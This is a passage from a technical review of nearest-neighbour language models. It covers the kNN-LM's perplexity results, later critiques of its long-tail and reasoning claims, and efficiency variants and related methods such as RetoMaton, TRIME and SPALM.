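The last row of the results tests the model on a different kind of text. The model trained on Wikipedia did badly on books, with a perplexity of 34.84. Adding a datastore built from 0.7 billion tokens of other books lowered this to 20.47 with no further training. Training the same network on those books gave 11.89. Measured by the average log-probability of the true token, the datastore closed about half the gap between the two models.

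The best mixing weight λ was much higher here, 0.65 against 0.25 on WikiText-103. At 0.65, a true token that is missing from the neighbours keeps only 35% of its base probability, so the neighbours have to be right much more often to justify the weight. They were evidently right often enough to improve on a base model that had learned little about fiction. Because the best λ can differ this much, it has to be chosen again on matching held-out text whenever the datastore or the kind of text changes.

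This experiment gives the hypothesis some further support. The network predicted the text of books poorly, but its context vectors, learned only from encyclopedia articles, were good enough to find useful matches in the books. However, the datastore also supplied a great deal of new text, so the improvement, unlike the one on WikiText-103, can't be credited to better use of text the network had already seen.

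Someone with one model and several kinds of text can use the model for all of them by building a separate datastore for each. However, this gives considerably worse perplexity than training on the new text.

### Phrase counts and memorising networks

Khandelwal and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether something simpler could replace the datastore. Many of the patterns that the kNN-LM predicted well were rare phrases, such as names. An n-gram model, which counts the words that followed the last few, can also capture those without context vectors. Mixing n-gram models with the transformer lowered perplexity on the validation text by only about 0.2 points, against 1.9 for the kNN-LM. They concluded that the learned vectors were essential because these can match contexts that share a meaning but differ in wording.

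Later work limits that conclusion to collections of about this size. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, removed the usual cap of about five words on phrase length. Their system finds the longest stretch of immediately preceding text that occurs in a collection and counts what came after it. To make this fast, they sort all positions in the collection alphabetically by the text that starts there, which puts every occurrence of a phrase side by side. The index needs seven bytes per token, while even a compressed kNN-LM key needs 64.

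Phrase counts became a strong complement to a neural model once they were drawn from 360 billion tokens, about 3,500 times as many as WikiText-103 contains. Mixing them with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 lowered its perplexity from 4.65 to 4.20, and extending the collection to 1.8 trillion tokens lowered it to 3.95. As in the 2019 experiments, models also improved when the system searched text they had already trained on. GPT-J's perplexity, for example, fell from 6.51 to 5.85.

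In one comparison on Wikipedia text, phrase counts reduced a smaller model's perplexity from 20.0 to 11.8, while a kNN-LM reduced it to 14.5. The phrase counts came from a much larger collection than the kNN-LM's datastore, which had at most 1.2 billion tokens. The result shows that a very large collection can make up for a cruder way of matching, but not that exact matching is the better method.

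Liu and colleagues also found that the phrase counts were good at finishing long words, common phrases and names, but poor at recalling facts, such as the first token of a name. Mixing them in could harm generated text, because they sometimes proposed an irrelevant token and the model then went off topic. Perplexity fell a lot despite both weaknesses.

The second experiment tested whether the network could hold the training set in its weights instead. Dropout, a standard safeguard in training, randomly switches off parts of the network at each step, which makes individual examples harder to memorise. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a transformer without dropout until it predicted all 103 million tokens of the training set perfectly. Its best perplexity on the validation text was 28.59, compared with 17.96 for the ordinary model. Mixing the two models gave a perplexity only 0.1 lower than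 the ordinary model's.

From this they conjectured that memorising text in the weights damages the network's ability to recognise similar contexts, whereas a datastore lets a system memorise the text without losing that ability. Xu and colleagues ran a slightly different version of the test, in which they continued training an existing model without dropout. Mixing in the memorising model lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 21.73, compared with 19.17 when using a datastore.

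Both tests are good evidence that simple overfitting cannot replace retrieval, but they don't show whether a network trained with a different objective could. The memorising networks learned to give all the probability to the one token that followed each context. A search instead gives a distribution over the tokens that followed many similar contexts, and neither experiment trained a network to reproduce that distribution.

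### The claim about rare facts

To find out where the method helped, Khandelwal and colleagues read through cases in which the neighbour distribution was much better than the base model's. They concluded that nearest-neighbour search is especially effective in the "long tail", the many patterns that are each rare, and gave factual knowledge as an example.

In one example, the text described Anzac Day and ended with people gathering "to", where the next word was "honour". The base model gave this word a probability of 0.025 and the neighbours gave it 0.995, because another article contained almost the same passage. At λ = 0.25, the mixture would give it about 0.27. In a second example, the text ended with a singer's performance in "Bizet's", and the next word was "Carmen". The base model gave it 0.167. The neighbours, which included passages about Mahler and about a London theatre, gave it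 0.624 before mixing.

A third case shows that the vectors do more than match phrases. The text said that a New Zealand rugby team had made "a significant impact on the", and the next word to predict was "development". Several neighbours from passages about a local rugby competition or a series of games also contained "impact on the", but the search gave 99.8% of the weight to one about the same team's captain.

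Khandelwal and colleagues chose these examples from cases where retrieval had helped, so the examples show the method at its best and can't be used to estimate how often it helps. Every quantitative result in their paper is a perplexity. Their claims about reusing training text, replacing training with a datastore and adapting to a new domain therefore all mean that the model assigned a higher average log-probability to the true next tokens. They did not test whether the model wrote better text, answered questions more accurately or combined retrieved facts.

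Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, systematically tested the long-tail claim. They added a WikiText-103 datastore to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and sorted the test tokens by how often they occurred in the datastore. They also rearranged WikiText-103 so that the test text contained more rare tokens and shared fewer phrases with the datastore. Retrieval cut perplexity by 25% on the original test text, from 14.37 to 10.74, but by only 9% on the rearranged text, from 17.30 to 15.68.

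For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore, the neighbours gave the correct token less probability on average than the base model did. The shortfall was largest for tokens with fewer than 1,000 occurrences. "FreeBSD", which occurred six times, averaged 0.029 from the neighbours and 0.320 from the base model, but "Song", which occurred about 67,000 times, averaged 0.525 from the neighbours and 0.421 from the base model. Rare contexts showed no special benefit from the neighbours either.

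The search often failed to find rare tokens. When a token had fewer than ten entries, even retrieving 1,024 neighbours usually returned none of them. Nishida and colleagues found that the keys of rare tokens lie further apart, with the keys of other tokens in between, and that compression distorts them more.

Nishida and colleagues' result does not transfer directly to the 2019 experiments, because GPT-2's training text excluded Wikipedia. They also acknowledge that perplexity can fall even when the average probability falls, if a few very unlikely tokens gain enough probability. Retrieval could therefore make rare words less likely on average, while some of its improvement in perplexity still comes from a few rare words like those in the hand-picked cases of 2019.

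## Adaptive weights, cheaper search and applications

The kNN-LM searches its datastore for every token and gives the result the same weight each time. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) found that the neighbours gave the true token less probability than the base model did for 61% of tokens in the WikiText-103 validation text. In those cases, mixing the two distributions lowered the probability of the true token, though overall perplexity still improved. A system that could recognise those cases in advance would be faster and more accurate.

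### Fewer searches, fewer entries, shorter vectors

On a machine with one graphics card and 32 processor cores, the base model scored 3,847 tokens a second, while the kNN-LM scored 277 using approximate distances. Recomputing the distances from the full keys on disk took more than a second per token.

He and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to skip searches that were unlikely to help. They trained a small network to choose λ from information available before the search, such as the context vector, the base model's confidence, and the number of different words that had followed the last few words in the training text. Training maximised the average of

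log p(w_t) − a · λ(c_t)

where p is the mixed distribution, c_t is the text so far, and the constant a penalises relying on the neighbours. The system then skips the searches with the smallest predicted λ and uses the base model alone. He and colleagues had to train this network on held-out text, because for any passage in the training set the datastore contains the passage itself. SPALM, another model from 2021, learns a similar gate while the language model itself is being trained.

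The second remedy was to shrink the datastore. Greedy merging goes through the entries and merges each one with close neighbours that have the same next token. Each surviving entry keeps a count of the entries it represents, and this count multiplies its exponential in the formula for p_kNN. Cruder methods did badly. Replacing clusters of entries with their averages cut the datastore to a fifth of its size but gave worse perplexity than having no datastore.

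The third remedy was to shorten the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most and discards the rest.

He et al. tested these methods on WikiText-103 and on legal text. For the legal text, they used a base model trained on news and a datastore of 19 million tokens of legal text.

| System | WikiText-103 perplexity | Tokens per second | Legal text perplexity | Tokens per second |
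|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.66 | 3,847 | 106.56 | 27,800 |
| kNN-LM | 16.65 | 277 | 12.64 | 1,052 |
| Fewer searches | 16.67 | 530 | 12.74 | 1,290 |
| Merged entries | 16.86 | 446 | 13.33 | 1,451 |
| Shorter vectors | 16.40 | 991 | 11.59 | 3,420 |
| All three | 16.67 | 1,835 | 12.29 | 5,708 |
| Base model fine-tuned on law | – | – | 8.61 | 27,800 |

Shortening the vectors to 512 numbers worked best, and it improved perplexity as well as speed, for reasons He and colleagues left open. Merging removed 40% of the entries in both datastores. The system could skip half of the searches on WikiText-103 but only a tenth on legal text, where the neighbours matched or beat the base model on 76% of tokens. With all three remedies, the kNN-LM ran 6.6 times faster on WikiText-103 at almost the same perplexity, but it was still only about half as fast as the base model.

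Fine-tuning gave much better results on legal text and did not slow the model down. A datastore therefore makes the most sense when training is impractical or the text changes often, unless it can also improve a fine-tuned model.

### Following the stored text

*Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling with Automaton-augmented Retrieval* (Alon, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes RetoMaton, a system that can skip searches and still use neighbours. Each entry also stores a pointer to the entry for the next position in its source text. Suppose a search at "The U.S." returns an entry whose value is "president", and the current text continues with "president". The next entry in that source is then probably a good neighbour for the next prediction, and the system can reach it by following the pointer.

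Pointers alone can reproduce only sequences that occur in the collection. Alon and colleagues therefore grouped entries with similar keys into clusters of about 100 and let the entries in each cluster share their pointers. Suppose the collection contains "The U.S. president is Joe Biden" and "The 46th president of the U.S. is Joseph Robinette Biden". The system can follow the second sentence as far as "is" and then switch to the first, producing a sentence that neither source contains. It weights the entries it reaches by their distance from the current context vector, as the kNN-LM does, and searches again when too few clusters remain reachable.

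This joins pieces of different texts, but only because their contexts look alike. No step compares what the two sentences say.

On WikiText-103, RetoMaton skipped 81% of the searches without raising perplexity above the kNN-LM's. When it searched at every token and also followed pointers, perplexity fell from 16.65 to 16.08, probably because an entry that has just predicted one token correctly is more likely to predict the next. On legal text, perplexity fell from 12.34 to 10.49. The model fine-tuned on law had a perplexity of 8.61, which an ordinary kNN-LM lowered to 7.93 and RetoMaton to 7.10, so retrieval can improve a fine-tuned model as well as substitute for fine-tuning.

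Legal text suits the method because it is repetitive. Of the five-token sequences in the legal validation text, 62% also occur in the training text, compared with 21% for WikiText-103. Wikipedia also contains long repeats. While predicting a test article about a 1910 silent film, RetoMaton followed a passage of more than 200 tokens from a stored article about another. The two passages are nearly identical until they give the number of actors who might be identified from a surviving photograph. The stored article gives three and the test article gives eight, so the pointer leads to the wrong number.

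Better perplexity did not lead to better results on other tasks in a later test. In *Rethinking Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), adding a RetoMaton built from Wikipedia text to a LLaMA model did not improve performance on downstream tasks, though it made the retrieved paths traceable.

### Weighting by the quality of the match

In the method of He and colleagues, a network sets λ before the search, without using its results. Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, instead set λ after the search, according to how closely the best neighbour matches, so that poor matches get less weight than good ones.

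One method sorts the tokens of the validation text by how similar each token's context vector is to its nearest key, divides them into 32 groups of equal size, and finds the best λ for each group. At test time, the system uses the λ for the current match's group. This lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 16.12 to 15.50, about 4%, and on PG-19, a collection of books, from 43.93 to 43.58. The method doesn't reduce the number of searches, because the system must search before it can judge the match. Measuring similarity by shared words instead of context vectors worked almost as well on WikiText-103, with a perplexity of 15.54.

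Drozdov and colleagues tested how much the kNN-LM relies on repeated wording by removing from the datastore every passage that shared eight or more consecutive words with the test text.

| Test text | Base model | Full datastore | Shared sequences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 |
| PG-19 | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 |

The gain fell by about three quarters on WikiText-103 but by only 15% on PG-19. The variable λ also almost stopped helping on WikiText-103, lowering perplexity only from 18.05 to 18.03. The test somewhat overstates the role of repeated phrases, because it removed a window of 200 tokens around each one, including other useful text. Even so, much of the kNN-LM's best-known result seems to come from near-copies of the test text in the training set.

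The books show that the method can also work without them. For example, "I floated down its historic" retrieved "slowly making their way up the majestic", and both continue with "stream". Retrieval also helped with more than names and facts. On WikiText-103, it helped with every part of speech that Drozdov and colleagues examined, and it reduced perplexity for adjectives by 16%.

### Translation

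*Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues, 2020) tests nearest-neighbour retrieval in machine translation, where the system itself writes the text. Each key represents a source sentence together with the translation so far, and each value is the next token of the translation. The rest works as in the kNN-LM, except that a temperature, usually 10 or 100, spreads the probability over more neighbours.

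Khandelwal and colleagues tested a leading German–English translation system using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording of a translation matches a human one. Adding a datastore made from the system's own training data raised its score on news from 37.6 to 39.1. The gains were larger in specialised fields when the datastore held translations from the same field. The score rose by 16 points on legal text and 14 on medical text, but by only about 3 on the Koran and on subtitles.

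One datastore covering all the fields raised the average over the five specialised fields from 33.8 to 43.0. The best previous result, 41.3, had required training on those fields. A datastore of news alone raised the average only to 34.9, so the relevance of the stored text mattered far more than its quantity.

Here the datastore contributes recall, mainly of a field's usual wording. In one example, the system had to translate a phrase about taming the military. The closest entries came from sentences about authority or control over the military in different countries and centuries, and all of them supplied the word "military". The base model, which processes both the source sentence and the unfinished translation in full, does the harder work of relating them.

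Searching billions of entries made translation about 100 times slower. *Fast Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2021) reduced this slowdown by finding stored uses of each word in the source sentence and searching only the translations of those words. The basic method remains in use, and *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) still lists better translation without retraining as the method's advantage.

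### Classification

A language model can classify a text by completing a sentence about it. To judge a film review, for instance, the system adds "It was" and checks whether "great" or "terrible" is the more likely next word. *kNN-Prompt* (Shi, Michael and colleagues, 2022) tested this with GPT-2 Large and a datastore of 465 million tokens. An ordinary kNN-LM raised average accuracy on nine tasks only from 56.2% to 56.6%. The main obstacle was that, more than half of the time, the neighbours gave a label word no probability. For example, a review might retrieve "silly", which doesn't raise the probability of "terrible".

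Shi and colleagues counted similar words towards each label and divided each word's probability by its probability when the prompt contained no review, which corrects for words that are common anyway. Accuracy rose to 69.6%, but the same changes without retrieval reached 67.1%, so the datastore accounts for only 2.5 points of the 13.4-point improvement.

Judging a text's topic or sentiment mostly requires recalling which words go with similar texts. In one case, the base model classified a news item about Sony's PSP console as sport because the item mentioned games. The retrieved neighbours included passages about Sony that continued with words such as "hardware", which pointed to technology.

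Two of the nine tasks require more than association, because the model has to decide whether one sentence implies another. The ordinary kNN-LM did not change accuracy on either task, which stayed at 53.1% and 48.2%. The full method reached 55.6% and 53.5%, but the published results show each component's effect only on the average over all tasks, so it is unclear whether retrieval helped with these two. Both sentences were already in the input, so the tasks do not test whether a model can combine retrieved facts. However, Shi and colleagues suggested that retrieving single tokens may limit a model's ability to reason about what it retrieves.

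### Text that can be removed

Output mixing keeps the stored text outside the network, so a system's owner can delete a document and be certain that it no longer affects any prediction. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) used this to reduce legal risk. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model only on public-domain text and permissively licensed software and related text. They put riskier material, such as copyrighted books, news and private emails, in datastores. They compared the model with Pythia, which is of similar size but was trained mostly on riskier text.

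The model's average perplexity was 19.0 on eight kinds of text unlike most of its training data, compared with 11.3 for Pythia. A kNN-LM lowered it to 12.0, closing 91% of the gap, while prompt retrieval lowered it to 16.9, closing 27%. The results varied widely by type of text. With its datastore, the model had a lower perplexity than Pythia on news (8.0 versus 12.0) but a much higher one on books (17.4 versus 12.6).

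This is one of the clearest results in favour of output mixing, but the comparison used a basic form of prompt retrieval. It added a single passage, chosen by word overlap, to the input of a small model that had not been trained to use such passages. The kNN-LM also used far more computation. With datastores of about 410 million tokens, it processed 32 tokens a second, compared with 479 for prompt retrieval and 1,829 for the base model.

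Predicting familiar running text is largely a matter of recall, as an experiment with the Harry Potter novels shows. Min and colleagues tested the model on each of the seven books in turn, with the other six in the datastore. Average perplexity fell from 17.4 to 12.9, but only to 16.5 when the datastore held other books and no Harry Potter. In one passage about a mass breakout, the system predicted "Azkaban", the wizards' prison, by retrieving an earlier book's sentence about someone being sent there.

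The datastore also raised average accuracy on ten classification tasks from 57.0% to 71.1%, about the same as Pythia's 70.8%. Some of this gain may have come from the lists of similar words borrowed from kNN-Prompt, which the model without a datastore did not use. On the one task that asked whether one sentence implies another, accuracy fell from 56.0% to 55.2%.

Prompt retrieval allows documents to be removed in the same way, so this advantage is not unique to output mixing. Neither method settles the legal question. Min and colleagues note that a datastore does not remove the need for permission to use copyrighted text, and that the system could still copy that text.

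### Tracing an answer to its source

A datastore can also help people check a model's answer without being used to write it. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds one from the documents in the model's prompt, then uses it to find which words in those documents best account for each word of the finished answer.

The method divides the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's success among its members. For entry i in a datastore D of N entries, the value is

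φ_i = (1/N) Σ_{S ⊆ D∖{i}} [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(N−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out entry i, and C(N−1, |S|) is the number of such subsets with |S| entries. In the version that Xiao and colleagues tested, v(S) is 1 if the nearest entry in S holds the answer's token and 0 otherwise. Suppose that, of three entries, only the nearest and the furthest hold the right token. The nearest then has a value of 5/6, the middle one −1/6 and the furthest 1/3. The furthest entry gets some credit because it would give the right token if the others were missing. Computing such values usually takes time that grows exponentially with the number of entries, but for nearest-neighbour predictions the time grows only with the square of that number.

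QuoteSum tests whether a method can match marked words in an answer to the passages they came from. With a Llama 3 model, TokenShapley was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a simpler method that compares context vectors. On a second test of the same kind, the scores were 82.2% and 70.8%. The margin may depend on how well the simpler method is implemented, since its developers had reported 90.0% on QuoteSum with another model, Mistral 7B, where TokenShapley scored 92.2%. On questions about Wikipedia pages, TokenShapley barely beat ContextCite, which removes sentences from the prompt and measures the effect on the answer.

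All of these tests involve tracing information to its source, which is a form of recall. An answer that combines facts is harder to trace, because an entry can get positive credit only if it holds the same token as the answer. If a model compares the opening dates of the Severn and Humber bridges and answers "Severn", the Humber Bridge's date gets no credit for that word, although the comparison required it.

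## The objection of 2021 that the model does not read what it retrieves

Most of these applications needed little more than recall. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) gave a general reason to expect output mixing to be limited to recall. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, the DeepMind paper that introduced RETRO, they observed that anyone can add the continuous cache and the kNN-LM to any model without training, but "this limits the model's ability to reason about the retrieved text".

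Borgeaud and colleagues made the remark in a review of earlier work and did not test it there. They compared their system with a kNN-LM by measuring perplexity on WikiText-103, and the two scored similarly when both searched Wikipedia. *A Survey on RAG Meeting LLMs* (2024), quoted earlier, makes a similar remark, also without a test.

Borgeaud and colleagues don't define reasoning. In their next sentence, they credit SPALM with addressing the limitation, because it passes the retrieved data through an extra trained gate, but object that retrieval still leaves most of the network unaffected. This suggests that their complaint is about how much of the network's computation can depend on the retrieved text. The formulas are enough to check that, but experiments are needed to show whether output mixing does worse on tasks that call for reasoning.

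The limit comes from where the retrieved text enters, although the wording also suggests that it comes from skipping training. Prompt retrieval skips training too but avoids the limit, and TRIME has the limit even though it trains its network, because it still mixes at the output.

### What reaches the prediction

A datastore entry made from "The Severn Bridge opened in 1966" has the date as its value and the base model's encoding of "The Severn Bridge opened in" as its key. The model computed this key when the datastore was built, before anyone had asked a question and separately from every other passage. At prediction time, the formula for p_kNN uses only the entry's token, "1966", and the key's distance from the current context vector.

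The word "Severn" can therefore affect the prediction only by making this entry closer or more distant. The final step does not record that 1966 belongs to the Severn Bridge. The words after the date have no effect on the entry, because the key covers only the words before it. If the sentence continued "fifteen years before the Humber Bridge", those words would be in other entries, each with its own key.

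The base model's distribution, p_base, does not depend on what the datastore contains. Replacing an encyclopedia with a cookbook would change p_kNN but not p_base. In the 2019 set-up, the datastore affects a prediction only through 1,024 tokens and their distances.

The objection applies less fully to the continuous cache, although Borgeaud and colleagues treat it together with nearest-neighbour models. The network processes the cached text before it reaches the current word, so some of that content may remain in the context vector or be available to attention.

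*Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation is Meta-Optimizer on Output Projection Layer* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by algebra. If distance is measured by dot product, p_kNN has the same form as an attention step, in which a softmax over the matches weights a sum of stored tokens. The paper also argues that mixing in this distribution acts like training the output projection layer, the part of the network that turns the context vector into logits. On this account, retrieval changes how the model converts the context vector into words, but not how it computes the vector.

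The kNN-LM's resemblance to attention does not give it the abilities of a transformer. In a transformer, later layers work on the result of each attention step, and even an induction head needs two steps in sequence. In a kNN-LM, only an average follows the weighted sum.

Nearest-neighbour search can come before a model's final step. *Memorizing Transformers* (2022) places it inside an attention layer near the top of the network. The search returns stored vectors instead of tokens, and a learned gate combines their weighted sum with the layer's ordinary attention, so the layers above can compute with the result. *GNN-LM* (2021) links the tokens of the input and of the retrieved contexts in a graph. A second network gathers information along these links before the system predicts the next token, so the words around a stored token can also affect the prediction. Both designs add trained parts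 that the kNN-LM lacks.

### Separate votes

Each neighbour adds exp(−‖q − k_i‖²) to the score of its own token, where q is the query and k_i is that neighbour's key. Other neighbours affect this contribution only through the total that divides all contributions equally. Rewriting one retrieved passage to say the opposite would therefore leave the relative weights of the other passages unchanged.

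To see what this means for joining facts, divide the neighbours into two groups, A and B, drawn from two passages. Let Z_A and Z_B be the groups' total votes, and p_A and p_B the distributions that each group would give alone. Then

p_kNN(w) = [Z_A · p_A(w) + Z_B · p_B(w)] / (Z_A + Z_B)

This is a weighted average, so no word can get more probability from the two passages together than from the more favourable one alone. Joining two facts requires a word to become likely only when both are available. For example, a reader needs both opening dates to tell which bridge opened first.

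p_kNN gives zero probability to every token missing from the neighbours, which is a serious handicap when the system has to work out the answer. If the question is how many years passed between the two openings, the neighbours may include "1966" and "1981" but not the answer, "15".

Sampling from the mixture makes the separation easy to see. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) describes a mixture as equivalent to picking one component model at random and letting it generate the result alone. In a kNN-LM, this means that with probability λ the system picks one neighbour, with a chance proportional to its vote, and copies its token. Otherwise the base model supplies the token without the datastore, so each sampled token comes from at most one passage.

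Some questions require an answer that meets two conditions. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) gives an example whose two facts are in different Wikipedia paragraphs: which actor starred in *Stargate SG-1* and appeared as a guest in an episode of *Twin Peaks*? The base model correctly answered Don S. Davis. With a datastore added, the search found only *Stargate* actors, and the system answered Michael Shanks.

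Finding passages about both series might not have helped. Suppose the *Stargate* passages give 0.3 to "Don" and 0.7 to "Michael", while the *Twin Peaks* passages give 0.3 to "Don" and 0.7 to "Kyle", for its lead actor, Kyle MacLachlan. With equal weights, the average gives "Michael" and "Kyle" 0.35 each and "Don" 0.30, so the only name that meets both conditions comes last. Multiplying the two distributions and rescaling would give "Don" a probability of 1, because each of the other names has zero probability in one distribution. Hinton recommended products partly because each component can enforce its own constraint, so the product can be much sharper than any single component.

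Multiplying the neighbours' distributions would not help the kNN-LM, however. Each neighbour puts all its probability on one token, so the product of two neighbours with different tokens is zero everywhere. In the question about which bridge opened first, neither date entry has "Severn" as its token, so no rule for combining the two entries could produce it.

Averaging can also understate the combined evidence when the system mixes the neighbours' predictions with the base model's. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) considers several forecasters who each give an event a probability of 0.9, based on different evidence. Together, their evidence should justify a higher probability, but the average is still 0.9. If two of the forecasters had started from even odds and their evidence was independent, the combined odds would be 81 to 1, or a probability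 of about 0.99. Satopää and Ungar prove that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always underconfident, even if each forecast is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 90% chance happen 90% of the time.

How much this matters depends on how much the evidence overlaps. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes two experts who each arrive at a probability of 2/3 after seeing a coin land heads. If they saw the same flip, 2/3 is the right combined forecast, but if they saw different flips, it is too low. A datastore built from the base model's own training text is closer to the same-flip case, so averaging is fairly sensible, while a datastore of new text is closer to the different-flip case. The comparison is loose because p_kNN may not be well calibrated.

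### When the neighbours change the answer

Systems that answer questions often write the most probable token at each step, so retrieval changes the answer only if it changes which token comes first. Suppose the base model prefers token y and the neighbours prefer token v. After mixing, v is ahead of y if

λ · p_kNN(v) + (1 − λ) · p_base(v) > λ · p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) · p_base(y)

Collecting the neighbours' terms on one side and the base model's on the other gives

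λ [p_kNN(v) − p_kNN(y)] > (1 − λ) [p_base(y) − p_base(v)]

The combined model ranks v above y only when λ times the neighbours' lead for v exceeds (1 − λ) times the base model's lead for y. *From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition for a trained network that replaces the datastore.

In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, the leads are 0.84 and 0.30, so the threshold is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.84), or about 0.26.

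The neighbours have the most influence when they all carry v. Their lead is then 1, and v wins if the base model's lead for y is below λ / (1 − λ):

| Mixing weight λ | The base model's lead must be below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 |
| More than 0.5 | Any lead |

Geng and colleagues chose among weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for models with seven or eight billion parameters. Borgeaud and colleagues chose 0.118 for their own kNN-LM, which lets unanimous neighbours overturn a lead of up to 0.13. Any disagreement among the neighbours lowers this limit. If 70% of their probability is on v and 30% on y, the limit at a weight of 0.3 drops from 0.43 to 0.17.

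The method can make v the top choice even when the base model gives it a low probability. In the Anzac Day example, the base model gives "honour" a probability of only 0.025, but at λ = 0.25 the word becomes the top choice unless the base model gives some other word more than about 0.36. The method can therefore supply a missing word when the base model has spread its probability over many candidates.

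Interpolation has much less effect on a confident mistake. Suppose someone new has taken over an office since the base model was trained, and the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the former holder's name and 0.1 to the new one. If all the retrieved neighbours have the new name, interpolating with λ = 0.3 raises its probability to 0.37, but the old name still has 0.49. Perplexity improves considerably, but the system still answers with the old name.

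Raising λ would correct more of these mistakes, but irrelevant neighbours would also overturn more correct answers. Drozdov and colleagues vary λ from token to token, making it larger when the matches are close. This helps if close matches tend to carry the right word, but a stored context can closely resemble the wording of a question and still be followed by the answer to a different question.

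### How far the argument reaches

Even if the objection is right, the search can take the question into account. In the kNN-LM of Khandelwal and colleagues, the query is the input to the last feed-forward network, so every attention layer has already processed the text. That text could be up to 3,072 tokens long in the WikiText-103 experiments. The query can therefore reflect inferences the base model has already made.

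Suppose the text is "The author of *Hard Times* was born in the city of". If the network has identified the author as Dickens, its context vector may be close to the one for "Dickens was born in the city of", and the search may return "Portsmouth". The system would then have combined a fact stored in its weights with one stored in the datastore. The vote formula allows this because the combination happens before the search, but it does not allow a single prediction to combine two facts that both come from the datastore. The system can still give the right answer by recall if some document already states the conclusion, for instance that the Severn Bridge is the older of the two.

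A system can also avoid the limit by writing out both bridges' dates before comparing them. The base model first has to write a phrase such as "The Severn Bridge opened in", so that the search finds the right entry. The date must then meet the condition above to be output, which is easiest when the base model has spread its probability over many years. The base model therefore has to select the facts to look up as well as draw the conclusion from them.

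This route has weaknesses that reading the passages would avoid. Only the chosen token enters the context, without the sentence it came from or any sign of how good the match was, so the base model has no direct way to check a retrieved date against its source. A wrong date also becomes part of the next query. In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) found that as the generated text grew longer, uncertainty rose faster in the neighbour distribution than in the base model's. They took this as a sign that searches based on the model's own writing are less reliable.

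Putting the retrieved passages in the prompt lets the model read them, but it may still write things they do not support. Asai and colleagues contrast this approach with methods that change the token probabilities directly at the output. Changing the probabilities directly can help with exact recall.

The formulas show what output mixing cannot do in one step, but not how often a real task needs it. Many questions in a test labelled as reasoning may each be answerable from one stored sentence, and a base model may handle the rest well enough if the neighbours don't overturn its answers. The formulas also don't show how often irrelevant neighbours will do so. Even when the right answer is put among the neighbours, it may not get enough votes. When Geng and colleagues tried this, the system still missed many questions.

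## Models trained to use retrieved text, 2021 to 2023

If output mixing is limited because the retrieved text arrives too late, a model that receives the text earlier and learns to use it during training should do better. TRIME, SPALM and RETRO, all published in 2021 or 2022, include retrieval in training. They differ in how much of the network the retrieved text can affect when the model makes a prediction:

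| Model | What the search returns | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| TRIME | Single tokens | The final probabilities |
| SPALM | Single tokens | The last context vector, just before the logits |
| RETRO | Passages of 128 tokens | Every third layer, from the sixth or ninth up |

### Training for output mixing

The kNN-LM searches with vectors that the base model learned for a different purpose. TRIME, which Zhong, Lei and Chen (2022) introduced in *Training Language Models with Memory Augmentation*, trains the vectors for the search as well. It sets the probability of each next token by the rule

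p(w) ∝ exp(h · o_w) + Σ_{j: x_j = w} exp(q · k_j / √d)

The first term is the exponential of the ordinary logit, where h is the context vector and o_w is the model's vector for w. The sum covers the stored contexts in which w came next. Each of its terms compares q, the current input to the last feed-forward network, with k_j, the same input at stored position j. These vectors have d entries. This is essentially the global normalisation that Grave and colleagues tried for the continuous cache, but they applied it only after training.

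Searching the whole training set at every step would be too slow, so during training the stored contexts come from the same batch, the group of text segments that the network processes before each adjustment of its weights. Training makes two contexts more similar if the same token followed both, and less similar if different tokens did. To imitate the results of a real search, Zhong and colleagues filled each batch with segments that shared many words, as measured by BM25, a standard word-overlap score. They also hid the current segment's earlier tokens 90% of the time, because the model otherwise relied on those instead of the other segments.

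After training, the system searches a full datastore and mixes at the output, as the kNN-LM does. Zhong and colleagues trained on WikiText-103 and tested on both WikiText-103 and books, building each datastore from the same kind of text as the test. The perplexities were:

| System | WikiText-103 | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 18.70 | 53.98 |
| TRIME without a datastore | 17.76 | 49.25 |
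| kNN-LM with a continuous cache | 16.23 | 32.87 |
| TRIME with a datastore | 15.41 | 27.84 |

Training the model for the search lowered perplexity by 5% on WikiText-103 and 15% on books, compared with the kNN-LM. But the training has to match how the model is later used. When Zhong and colleagues gave a datastore to a version trained only with earlier tokens of the same segment, its validation perplexity rose slightly, from 17.10 to 17.40.

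Part of the kNN-LM's shortfall therefore came from using vectors that were not trained for search. Training them for search improves the neighbours retrieved, but TRIME still mixes in those neighbours only at the output, so it cannot combine two retrieved facts in one prediction.

### A gate before the logits

SPALM combines the retrieved tokens with the context vector instead of with the probabilities. Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and Kong (2021) describe it in *Adaptive Semiparametric Language Models*. A separate, fixed transformer supplies the keys, and the search usually returns four tokens. The model looks up its own word vector y_k for each token and averages these vectors:

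m = Σ_k a_k y_k, where a_k = exp(y_k · h) / Σ_j exp(y_j · h)

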